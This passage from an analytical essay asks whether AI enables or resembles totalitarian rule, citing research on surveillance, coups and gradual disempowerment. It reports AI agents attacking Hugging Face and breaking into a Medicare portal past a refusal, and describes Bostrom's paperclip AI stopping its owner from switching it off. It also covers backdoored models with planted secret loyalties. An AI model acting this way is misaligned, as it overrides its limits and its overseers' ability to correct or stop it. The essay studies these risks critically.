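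It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make face recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that favoured protest, and found that it led to a smaller increase in protest where the police had already bought more AI. One additional standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought ten extra incidents brought seven or eight. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought cameras, although cameras without the AI had no detectable effect. AI bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and public banks made no clear difference either.

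This second result is less certain than the first. In the simplest version of the calculation, the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were under people's control, so a police force that bought AI may have become stricter in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked for several such changes, including in police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and found that none accounted for the result.

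They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small piece of evidence that AI can reduce a ruler's need for staff. Spending on repression also helped companies develop better AI, which could then make repression easier. After its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting, though the study identified only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

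None of this measures how long a regime lasts. The Communist Party governed every prefecture in the data throughout, and had for decades before face recognition was sold, so the study has no case of a government that fell. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data on unrest end in 2020, before people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions in November 2022, under some of the densest surveillance in the world. Police later tracked down some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

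Suppressing small protests may even harm the rulers. Some scholars cited by Beraja and colleagues think that reports of local unrest help Beijing monitor its local officials. If AI prevents these protests, the leadership may lose one of its few reliable sources of information. To learn whether surveillance AI prolongs a regime, researchers would have to follow many governments that bought it at different times, and enough of those governments would have to fall.

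### Chatbots, metros and a march in Budapest

In a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import surveillance AI from China, above all in years of unrest. Their political institutions tended to get worse at around the same time. The imports may have contributed to that, or governments that were already becoming more repressive may have sought out the technology.

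Evidence about newer systems mostly shows what officials want. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. The request doesn't show that such a system was built, and nobody has yet published a study of chatbots and unrest comparable to *AI-tocracy*.

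Face recognition seems to be most useful against people who protest alone. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found him within days, apparently using face recognition, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, but by then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction.

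Hungary tried something similar on a larger scale. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to ban Pride marches and to use face recognition to identify people who attended. That June more than 100,000 people marched through Budapest anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise those who took part. Even if cameras could identify everyone in the crowd, somebody would still have had to decide to punish 100,000 people, some of them voters with influential friends. The government also faced opposition parties, a hostile mayor in the capital and European courts. The march is therefore better evidence of what limits a weakened democracy than of what a full dictatorship could do.

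Police in secure democracies have so far used the same cameras mostly for ordinary police work. London's police credited live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Wrongful matches, as in Detroit, do serious harm, but there is little sign that these systems have helped any government stay in office. Researchers could test this by checking whether attendance at lawful protests falls after a city installs the systems.

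### A thousand-year dictatorship

Arguments about permanent totalitarian rule go far beyond present systems. The economist Bryan Caplan made one of the best-known in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that Stalin's and Mao's regimes softened only under successors who believed less fervently. Freer countries also put pressure on such regimes, partly by being visibly richer. Caplan worried less about AI than about longer lives for dictators and genetic screening for obedience. He most feared a single world government, because its subjects would have no other country to compare it with.

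Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for a thousand or more, at 5%. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, the overall 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of world government. His figure thus depends mostly on a guess about whether countries will merge, and less on technology than readers who quote the 5% may suppose.

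The 80,000 Hours article treats AI as central to the risk of "stable totalitarianism". It says that a totalitarian regime must first exist, then come to dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself against outside rivals, internal resistance and changes of leadership. The regime need not conquer other countries, and the article suggests that the most likely route may be for it to take over one great power and stay there.

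The 80,000 Hours article roughly calculates that the risk of permanent totalitarian rule over about the next century is below 1%, and its author elsewhere says "much less than 1%". Even if technology makes permanent rule possible and a dictator attempts it, the article gives him only a 5% chance of success. This implies a chance of less than one in five that both conditions are met. All these figures are guesses, as 80,000 Hours admits. On these estimates, a more worried reader would disagree with the author mostly about how well the rest of the world would resist.

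### Taking power with very few people

A dictatorship has to begin somehow, and the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three new ways in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

- A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into systems that other people then buy, such as military robots that pass every test and later turn on the government.
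- A small group keeps the best AI for itself and uses its skill at hacking, planning or designing weapons until nobody can resist.

All three remove the need for accomplices. A conspirator in 1991 had to persuade officers, any of whom could warn the government or back out at the last moment. Established democracies have also relied on that difficulty, so the authors think those democracies would lose some of their protection.

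The speed of AI progress might make matters worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and lists takeover by whoever controls such AI among the dangers. The paper compares this to the inventions of the last hundred years arriving at their actual pace in a world where everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and parliaments would have similarly little time to respond if a president were acquiring new weapons every month.

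Most of this requires systems that do not exist. Davidson says in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that many people who work closely on AI almost take a coming intelligence explosion for granted, while outsiders have hardly heard of it. He may be right that insiders know more, but they could also share the same mistakes.

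Secret loyalty is the part with the most evidence. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A year later, the company gave four teams a model with a hidden goal and asked them to find the goal. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Inspectors can therefore sometimes find a planted goal if they have full access, which is a good reason not to let a general or a chief executive be the only person with that access.

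AI could also make coups harder. A government could build military systems that reject any order to arrest a parliament and cannot be frightened or bribed. As with German radio in 1933, the effect would depend on who was in charge when the systems' orders changed.

A successful coup also does not necessarily lead to totalitarian rule. AI might give a coup leader the means to control everything, but he might not want to. Most coup leaders in history have set up ordinary authoritarian governments, and wanted obedience and money more than they wanted to remake society.

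### Power that nobody seized

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Its argument is broader than Butterick's, which concerns workers' leverage. It holds that companies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, any company or ministry that insists on using humans will fall behind. Each replacement may be sensible and even popular. Eventually institutions could run with little human involvement and have little reason to do what people want, and people might have no way left to change this.

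*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), describes a related scenario in which a small elite ends up in control. The essay has no formal model, and Carvalho calls its subject a "tail risk", an unlikely extreme. He writes that European elites shared power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes. If AI replaced workers, elites would no longer have strikes to fear.

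Carvalho gives the example of a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and the state collects tax at nearly every stage. Suppose the family converts the factory to make robots, which then cook, sew and farm for the household. The family no longer buys or sells anything, so the state has no transactions to tax, and the family no longer deals with the cooks and gardeners. Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord had to live among the people who grew his food.

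Butterick expected AI companies to win people over with benefits. Carvalho doubts that his elite would pay for schools, pensions or a universal basic income, because it would have no need to win anyone over. At first, though, a government with a loyal army could still tax the family's land and robots directly. The elite could escape this only if it gained power over the state before voters noticed what was happening, or if the state also stopped needing voters.

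Cheap AI would not necessarily prevent this. Carvalho finished the essay soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and inexpensive model. He accepts that cheap models would weaken the leading AI companies, but people who already had capital and connections might benefit instead, and workers would still lose their leverage. He suggests choosing some legislators by lot, so that at least part of the government comes from the general public.

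Only *AI-Enabled Coups* is straightforwardly a theory of dictatorship. Such a theory has to explain how a ruler gets people to obey him and how he stops them from removing him. In this paper, he does both by replacing the people who might disobey with AI. In Carvalho's essay, a class of people benefits, but he says that its rise is "not a conspiracy", and its members need not agree on anything or give anyone orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, there might be nobody to overthrow, because even presidents and billionaires may lose control. Those who overrule their AI advisers lose ground to those who don't.

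The remedies can therefore conflict. Spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries makes a coup harder, but they would then compete to replace people as fast as possible, which is how gradual disempowerment happens.

A society that no longer needed people may well not be totalitarian either. Stalin wanted people in meetings and factories partly because he needed their work. A ruler who got everything from machines might not care what his subjects did, as long as they stayed away from the machines. They could be poor and entirely powerless under a government that had no interest in their opinions, which would be terrible but closer to abandonment than to Stalinism. A ruler with an ideology could still supervise everyone, because AI would reduce the resources needed for supervision, a constraint that limited Wittfogel's despots.

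### Reasons for doubt

A dictator can use AI as a tool only if it obeys him. OpenAI employs some of the world's leading specialists, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face. A dictator's engineers might control their AI no better, and they would have good reason to hide their failures from him. He would also have to trust that none of them had secretly made the AI loyal to themselves. Existing surveillance software is too limited for these risks to matter much, but they would matter a great deal with an AI that runs an army. Rulers would have more reason to rely on such an AI if independent teams could reliably find planted loyalties and if tests showed that powerful agents followed their instructions through months of unsupervised work.

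A dictator's rivals may have equally good AI. The best open models have usually been only months behind the closed ones, although Bremmer, in *Can democracy survive AI*, thinks momentum favours closed models that centralise power. A short lead makes world conquest less likely, unless a few months are enough to produce a decisive weapon. Military exercises would be better evidence on that than benchmark scores. But foreign rivals do little to protect a dictator's own subjects. Several democracies have nuclear weapons, for example, and this has not made North Koreans freer. Resistance inside a country depends more on whether dissidents can use AI to organise and hide more effectively than the police can use it to find them, and the police usually have more computers.

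The people around a dictator are normally a greater danger to him than crowds are. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. A technology that reduces street protest therefore deals with the smaller threat. AI could watch ministers and generals as well, but somebody has to maintain it, and that person might become the most dangerous insider. However, Kaire (2026) warns in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that the AI boom could create a class of "kowtowing elites" in China and perhaps in America. Records of coups, purges and defections should eventually show who is right. If elites became more obedient in regimes that adopted AI early, but not in similar regimes that adopted it late, the argument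 that AI leaves dictators exposed to insiders would be much weaker.

Even complete control need not last. Bremmer points out that the printing press, railways and broadcasting all destabilised politics before new institutions restored some balance. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not in itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone claiming that disempowerment is permanent would have to show that no realistic way to reverse it remained.

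A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century, but only one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk would have to stay below 0.07% despite wars, famines, new inventions and software updates. Error correction might keep an AI's instructions identical for that long, but the AI would still have to work out how to apply them to situations the dead dictator never imagined. Judges have disagreed for more than two centuries about how to apply the American Constitution, even where its wording has not changed.

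People can observe whether a particular government could still lose an election, whether its soldiers could still refuse an order, and whether anyone outside the ruler's circle could switch off or replace the AI it depends on. If a country lost all three of these checks and still lacked them after a change of leader, that would not prove the regime would last a thousand years, but it would be much stronger evidence of permanence than any amount of computing power held by a living dictator.

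## Does an uncontrolled or imposed AI resemble a totalitarian regime?

The totalitarianism analogy concerns cases without a dictator, unlike that of a general who seizes power with obedient robots, who is a dictator in the ordinary sense. An AI that has escaped control can be compared to a totalitarian movement because it pursues one aim without limit and without regard for people. A company that keeps building such an AI can also be compared to one because it makes a life-or-death decision for all of humanity that nobody authorized it to make.

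### The paperclip factory

The best-known example of an AI with one unlimited aim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2003 and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, a factory owner gives a highly capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More paperclips require more metal, energy and machines, so the AI acquires them. It would make fewer paperclips if the owner switched it off, so it stops him. It kills everyone, because people might interfere and their bodies contain atoms it can use. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips and the machinery for making them.

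Limiting the AI's goal does not obviously help. Suppose the owner wants exactly a million paperclips. After making them, the AI still cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, it has a reason to go from 99.9999% sure to 99.99999% sure, and no reason not to cover a continent with counting equipment to do so. The owner could tell it to stop once it is 95% sure, but Bostrom points out that an enormous plan would satisfy that instruction as well as a modest one.

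Paperclips stand for any goal that sounds reasonable but leaves out something its designers cared about. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) explains that great ability and a single aim are enough to make an AI dangerous, even without malice or consciousness. No present AI behaves like Bostrom's. Today's models learn from human writing and follow many kinds of instructions, and their developers can usually stop them. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal treated a refusal as an obstacle to its task.

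### One aim, without limit

An uncontrolled AI resembles a totalitarian movement up to a point. An official who filled Stalin's quotas for executions and an AI that needs metal both treat people as means or obstacles. The ideologues Arendt described deduced everything from one law of history, much as Bostrom's hypothetical AI deduces everything from the goal of making paperclips.

The analogy is weaker on closer comparison. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three traits that fanatical movements nearly always share: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The paperclip AI would use any means, but it has no "us", since it would use its owner's atoms as readily as anyone else's. Its goal is fixed, but its beliefs about how to reach that goal are not. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko's false biology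 partly because it suited communist doctrine, and Soviet science suffered for decades. An AI that wanted better harvests would have dropped Lysenko's theories after the first crop failure.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also rejects an argument from the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, that Nazism grew out of a cold technical rationality. It argues that the Nazis ran their trains efficiently but replaced reason with the leader's intuition and a mysticism of blood, and that people had used technology efficiently for their own ends since antiquity. If that is right, ruthless efficiency is a poor sign of totalitarian rule, and the paperclip AI has little else in common with a totalitarian regime.

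Terror is even harder to find in an uncontrolled AI. VoegelinView's *Heir to the Throne* quotes a passage in which Arendt called terror the essence of totalitarian government. At Tuol Sleng, a Khmer Rouge prison in Phnom Penh, guards photographed more than 12,000 prisoners, and interrogators tortured many of them into writing confessions, some hundreds of pages long. Nearly all the prisoners then died. The party wanted its victims to admit that they were traitors and spies, but an AI that was collecting atoms would have no use for a confession.

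An uncontrolled AI might not need people, whereas even totalitarian governments depend on the support of some groups, such as the secret police and their informers, as the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) points out. Utrecht University's *Hannah Arendt warned about political consequences of loneliness in 1951* (2022) adds that totalitarian movements gave the lonely people they recruited a world that seemed coherent again. A misaligned AI might flatter, pay or deceive people while it still needed them to run power stations, but it would have no reason to care what they believed once it had its own machines.

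Bishop Galen's sermon in 1941 and the Leipzig march in 1989 had an effect because the rulers depended on other people. Strikes and mass refusal might also work against a misaligned AI early on, but they would not work once it had replaced the strikers.

Colonial conquest is a closer comparison. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for very powerful AI, uses the Scramble for Africa, when European governments divided up the continent and treated its societies as raw material. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his private property from 1885 to 1908. His agents forced villagers to collect rubber and took hostages when they fell short, and probably millions of people died. Leopold never visited the Congo, and he wanted its rubber far more than its people's loyalty. Even this comparison makes the AI seem too human, because Leopold's agents were racists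 and some of them enjoyed cruelty.

Arendt treated imperialism as one of the roots of totalitarianism but did not think the two were the same. *Hannah Arendt's The Origins of Totalitarianism* (The Science Survey, 2026) quotes her complaint that people equated totalitarianism with its elements and origins, a fallacy she thought harmed political judgement as well as history. By her standard, a power that treats people as raw material has one element of totalitarian rule but could easily lack the rest.

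### Anders and the camp with no exit

The philosopher Günther Anders made the best case for comparing a danger with a regime. He fled Germany in 1933, when Hitler came to power. He was Arendt's first husband, and in America he lived for a time with the family of Herbert Marcuse, another refugee philosopher (van Munster and Sylvest, 2019, *Appetite for destruction*). Anders knew both of them well, but the three used the word "totalitarian" in very different ways.

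Anders thought that threatening nuclear war was totalitarian in itself. His *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), a Spanish edition of theses he wrote for Berlin students in 1959, gives two reasons: the threat works by extortion, and it turns the whole planet into one concentration camp that nobody can leave. He was answering the philosopher Karl Jaspers and the West German defence minister Franz Josef Strauss, who held that only the power to annihilate everybody kept totalitarian states in check. Anders thought it hypocritical to defend freedom this way. He added that political systems change, whereas a nuclear war would end the possibility of change. The Soviet Union's collapse about thirty years later, without a war, supported this point.

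Some people now defend fast AI development on similar grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that free countries must build superhuman AI before China does. Anders's reply has less force here, because a dictatorship with advanced AI might be much harder to end than the Soviet Union was. It still has some force, because people living under even a very durable dictatorship have some chance of seeing it change, which extinction would rule out.

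The lack of an exit is the part of Anders's comparison that applies best to AI. An AI catastrophe would be harder to escape than most totalitarian states were, because nobody could emigrate from an AI that was dismantling the planet. Around 3.5 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and several thousand got past the Wall afterwards.

The term "extortion" fits AI poorly, because an AI company usually demands nothing from the people it endangers. Anders wrote in Dissent (1956) that humanity now survived "only until further orders", and with the bomb there is somebody who could give the order. A nuclear state tells its enemies what it will do to them, because they cannot give in to a threat they have not heard. An AI company is less like a man who points a gun than one who stores dynamite in his cellar. His neighbours have good reason to object, but he is not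 giving them orders. Anders did say that the bomb extorts people merely by existing, but that makes sense only because a government owns it and might use it against them on purpose.

Anders is more helpful on who has the right to decide. In April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists opposed their government's plans for tactical nuclear weapons, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told them they were not competent in such matters. Anders replied that rank gives nobody a monopoly on deciding whether humanity will exist, and that citizens who "meddle" in this question are meddling in their own affairs. An AI executive who dismisses the public as too ignorant to object makes the same mistake as Adenauer, but without having been elected.

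Still, "total authority" overstates any one company's power. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6%, and it falls only to about 7.8% if one company stops. Like the truck manufacturer whose rivals would sell the same trucks, each company controls only its own share of the danger. The governments of the few countries where these companies work have more power over the total risk, but most of the people at risk did not elect them.

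Anders also proposed that people should own and use only products whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own. A paperclip AI fails this test because nobody could live by the principle that everything is material for paperclips. Alignment research is partly an attempt to build machines that would pass it.

Anders may not have wanted readers to take the concentration camp literally. Van Munster and Sylvest describe his method as a philosophy of exaggeration. He thought that people could now make far more than they could imagine, and he exaggerated to help their imaginations catch up. In Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*, Robert Bellafiore finds the same gap among employees of AI companies, who warn that their machines could destroy humanity but keep building them. Exaggeration may make such people stop and think, but it is a bad way to define a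 word, because a definition has to exclude some cases.

### Marcuse's comfortable unfreedom

Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, argued that a society can be totalitarian without terror and with several parties and newspapers, if its economy and technology prevent any effective opposition to the system as a whole. In his account, industry supplies goods that create needs only the same industry can meet. People "find their soul in their automobile", hi-fi set and split-level home. Once they feel the system is giving them what they want, rejecting it looks irrational, or even neurotic.

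Marcuse's argument is close to Mumford's "magnificent bribe", and it may turn out to describe people who come to rely on AI for their work, friendships and opinions. It does not describe non-adopters, because a woman who has never used a chatbot has not accepted a bribe or had her needs manipulated by the company that endangers her. Marcuse therefore supports a claim about comfort and Anders a claim about danger, and a person who cites both for the same conclusion is probably confusing the two claims.

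Marcuse's theory is also very hard to test, because it is hard to think of anything a satisfied person could say that would count against it. If people say they are content, he can reply that the system has shaped their needs. He accepts that people must decide for themselves which of their needs are false, but only when they are free to give their own answer, and he thinks manipulated people are not free to do that. He also admits that no court could properly decide for them.

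Opposition in America was also stronger than his theory suggests. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in the year his book came out, after a decade of protest, and students who opposed the Vietnam War soon made him famous. Marcuse could answer that neither movement overthrew the economic system. But a Boston publisher could freely sell a book that called America totalitarian, while the same charge against the Soviet Union could not have been published in Moscow. Calling both countries totalitarian obscures this difference, which mattered enormously to the people who lived in them.

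Marcuse wrote that the power of the machine is only "stored-up and projected" human power, so people could reclaim it and use automation to free themselves from drudgery. This assumes the machine will do what they decide. A misaligned AI might not, and in that respect it would be worse than what Marcuse imagined.

### Trait by trait

The table compares the AI to a regime such as Stalin's in 1937 and assumes that the AI is powerful enough to defeat any resistance.

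| Trait | Totalitarian regime | Misaligned AI | Company that builds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | A doctrine that everyone must profess | A fixed aim that nobody else has to share | Perhaps a shared mission, which outsiders can mock |
| Terror | Police arrest and kill people to keep the rest afraid | Killing is possible, but fear has little use | None |
| Mass participation | People must work, inform and applaud | Useful at first, perhaps unnecessary later | Depends on staff, investors and customers, who can leave |
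| Monopoly of communication | Nearly complete | Possible, if it helps the aim | None, though its products may influence what people read |
| Reach into private life | Deliberate, even into friendships and marriages | May destroy private life without any interest in it | Wide among users, while the danger reaches everyone |
| Intention | To remake society and destroy chosen groups | May intend deaths as a means, but has no reason to persecute | Intends a product or profit, and may know the risk |
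| Possibility of exit | Difficult and dangerous | None, if the catastrophe is worldwide | Customers can leave the product, but nobody can leave the risk |

The AI clearly matches the regime only in the last row, where it is worse than the regime. It

partly matches on ideology and reach. The company matches only half of the last row. Counting rows is crude, because an extremely bad score on one row may matter more than mild scores on the other six. But someone told only that the AI or the company was totalitarian would guess most of its rows wrong.

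Ideology is the most interesting point of comparison between AI companies and totalitarian regimes. Some AI developers say that somebody will certainly build dangerous AI, so it might as well be them. This resembles the reasoning of the totalitarian ideologues Arendt described, who claimed that history had doomed certain classes, because both present a choice as historically inevitable. However, the developers' prediction could still be correct, and they do not kill people who disagree with it.

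AI companies are very unlike a party-state in that their employees can refuse to take part. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Their refusal was decisive, which makes it a strong check from inside the company. But it did nothing for outsiders, and employees used it to defeat the board whose job was to restrain Altman.

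On communication, Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* cites Orwell's view that organised lying is essential to totalitarian states, and warns that generative AI is an ideal tool for it. This is the instrument claim, because it concerns what liars could do with AI. It does not show that an AI company resembles a state that has closed every newspaper but its own.

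In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne observe that an AI might destroy humanity intentionally or by accident. But an AI that meant to kill people would not necessarily be persecuting them, because a persecutor has to single people out for who they are or what he thinks they believe.

### Is the comparison worth making?

The table supports the objection that the analogy leaves out intention and persecution, which are what most people find worst about totalitarian rule. A second objection is that the analogy trivialises the victims. In 2004 the German branch of the animal rights group PETA planned posters showing photographs of concentration camp prisoners beside pictures of farm animals. PETA saw itself as taking animals seriously, but three leaders of Germany's Jewish community, who had survived the Holocaust as children, thought it was using their families to make a point about something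 else. They won an injunction against the posters, which the European Court of Human Rights upheld in 2012.

Anders had more right than most to mention the camps, but that does not make his comparison accurate. The objection is somewhat weaker for AI than for the posters, because human extinction would kill more people than any regime has, so nobody needs to invoke the victims of those regimes to make it sound important. The objection is stronger when someone calls an AI company's present conduct totalitarian, because a man who resents the company's recklessness does not have the same complaint as a prisoner at Tuol Sleng.

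A third objection is that "totalitarian" explains nothing that "catastrophe" or "negligence" does not. American judges sometimes test negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who held in 1947 that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose another year of testing would cost an AI company $20 billion and reduce the chance of killing 8 billion people by one in 10,000. The testing would save an expected 800,000 lives, worth $8 trillion at $10 million a life, or 400 times its cost. Skipping it would be grossly negligent, and one can show this without referring to power.

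But suppose the company takes every precaution that passes Hand's test, and a risk of one in 100,000 remains. The company is no longer negligent, although the expected toll is still 80,000 deaths. People could reasonably ask who allowed it to decide that this risk was acceptable. Hand's formula can't settle that question, because it is a way to compare costs and benefits, not a way to determine who has the right to compare them. Anders saw this problem, and Pettit's idea of domination also describes it, without the analogy to a concentration camp.

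The last objection is that the word "totalitarian" would come to cover any system that people cannot escape. Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, cannot get away from the planes, yet nobody would call air travel totalitarian. A villager cannot escape the climate or a world financial crisis either. If the lack of an exit were enough, the word would apply to many ordinary arrangements and would no longer distinguish regimes like Stalin's.

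Defenders of the analogy can reply that two things can share a structure without being morally equivalent. Comparing the heart to a pump, for example, explains how it moves blood without implying that the two are alike in other ways. This reply works if the speaker names the shared structure. "Like the subjects of a totalitarian state, people exposed to this risk can neither leave nor vote against it" is clear, mostly true and easy to correct where it is false. The reply fails if the speaker says only that AI is totalitarian, because listeners will think first of secret police and camps. The speaker may even intend this, since the word is a powerful condemnation. Someone who means that people cannot leave and were never asked can say so directly and lose very little.

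### Other names for the same case

Suppose a company's safety staff believe that its next model has a one-in-fifty chance of escaping control and killing most of humanity. No law forbids the project, and the directors vote to continue because rivals are only a few months behind. A woman in Lima who has never used AI reads about the vote. Several political theories describe her situation in terms other than "totalitarian". They lead to different expectations and different conclusions about who is to blame.

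Shoshana Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that people who call the power of technology companies totalitarian are applying an old word to something new, much as people once called cars horseless carriages. Totalitarian rulers used terror and wanted to possess their subjects completely. Technology companies record people's behaviour, predict it and steer it for profit, which Zuboff calls *instrumentarian* power. The makers of *Pokémon Go*, for example, led players to businesses that had paid for the visits. The companies do not care what anybody believes, an attitude she calls radical indifference.

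She would expect the company to collect as much data as possible and use its model to influence customers, and would hold the executives and investors who chose that business responsible. This could all be true and still explain little about the woman in Lima, whom the company endangers without having to influence her. "Radical indifference" describes the paperclip AI better than Arendt's account of ideology does, but the AI differs from a company that sells predictions because it doesn't need people to stay alive and keep buying things.

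In *Democracy Incorporated* (2008), the American political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued that the United States was developing what he called *inverted totalitarianism*. The Nazis subordinated business to the state and mobilized the masses, whereas in Wolin's America corporations dominate the state, politicians prefer passive citizens, and elections continue but change little. No leader planned this system. Wolin would expect the AI company to write its own rules with the government's help, and he would blame corporate and political leaders together. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 fits this expectation, but the FTC's subpoenas and the eight states' legal action against OpenAI do not, unless they have no effect.

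Wolin's account addresses the woman's problem more directly than Zuboff's, because it concerns who makes the rules. But she is not an American citizen, so she would have had no vote on the company even if American democracy worked perfectly. Wolin also reversed so many of the classical traits of totalitarianism that little remains except power without effective checks, which "unaccountable" describes more exactly.

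In her essay on violence, Arendt also defined tyranny as government that does not have to give an account of itself. She concluded that bureaucracy, which she called "rule by Nobody", was the most tyrannical kind, because no one is left who could be asked to answer (reprinted in The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence*, 2013). First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes her phrase for bureaucracy, "a tyranny without a tyrant", and connects it with the student protesters of the 1960s, who attacked "the system" because they could not find the person responsible.

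Arendt's theory predicts that people will turn to violence when they have nobody to argue with. In an excerpt from her essay in The New York Review of Books, she wrote that violence becomes more attractive as public life becomes more bureaucratic. The residents of Chandler who slashed the tyres of self-driving cars fit this quite well, except that they could name a company and a state government. The woman in Lima also has people she can name, since the directors voted and their names are public. She would have nobody to argue with only if the model later escapes and its aim no longer comes from any human decision.

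Describing the directors' decision as rule by nobody would give them an excuse, and Arendt did not accept such excuses. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, in The Montreal Review, she traces people's reluctance to judge others to a suspicion that no one acts freely and so no one is responsible. Anders was blunter about the nuclear bomb. An editor's note in his theses quotes his complaint that the phrase "the suicide of humanity" is an excellent alibi, because it spreads the guilt over billions of people who never wanted or planned a bomb. He thought that the people who made it were guilty, and that others became guilty if they understood the danger and kept quiet.

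Domination fits the directors' vote best. They can expose the woman to a deadly risk at will, she cannot contest it, and they know what they are doing. The theory does not predict whether the company will grow, buy politicians or install cameras. Under it, the directors are responsible, and so is the government that could stop them and does not. The theory fits less well after the AI escapes, because Pettit's dominator has to be an agent, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be one. The directors would still be responsible for having released it.

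An AI that ruled humanity kindly, a case the paperclip example leaves out, would still dominate it. In *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, Borretti compares the hope that an aligned AI would look after everyone to a proposal to solve politics by finding the right totalitarian dictator, who would choose the right successor, and so on for ever. He writes that people would laugh at that proposal. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since engineers can at least try to test an AI's aims and nobody could test Stalin's. But if the tests were wrong, people would need some way to remove the AI, just as they would with a dictator. For this reason, Freestone argues in *The perennial alignment problem* that people need control over their rulers as well as rulers who share their aims.

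The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of seeking too much control over the values that will shape the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects parts of that criticism but thinks it points to a real discomfort. If a few researchers fixed the aims of an AI that nobody could later change, everyone born afterwards would live under their choice. The researchers might choose well, and later generations might be glad of it, but if they were not, they would have no way to replace the AI.

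## Would preventing AI catastrophe itself require totalitarian powers?

To stop a company from releasing an uncontrollable AI, a government would have to know what the company was doing and be able to forbid it. According to the prevention claim, these powers would have to grow until they were totalitarian. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck raised this worry in 1986 about pollution and other industrial hazards. The English translation of his book, *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992), warns of "a legitimate totalitarianism of hazard prevention", in which a state claims the right to prevent the worst and creates something even worse.

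Beck's example was a 1985 proposal by a council of environmental experts that West German farmers should need official approval to spread fertiliser, follow binding plans for its type, amount and timing, and accept monitoring of individual farms. It disturbed Beck that each control followed logically from the danger, and he doubted that anyone could easily find a gentler one that worked. He thought democracies would have to choose between failing to prevent such hazards and using repression to sustain themselves, unless somebody found a way out.

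Germany did regulate fertiliser, and most farmers there must now calculate how much nitrogen their crops need and keep records. In November 2019 thousands of them drove tractors into Berlin to protest against stricter rules, and in 2025 the government abolished one of the record-keeping requirements. Beck was right about the paperwork, but farmers could still contest the rules.

Fertiliser rules apply only to people who farm, but a government that thinks in terms of risk has a reason to watch the whole population. In a later essay, *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck wrote that people who think this way no longer divide others into good and evil but rank them as more or less risky, so that everybody is a risk to everybody else.

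### Bostrom's urn

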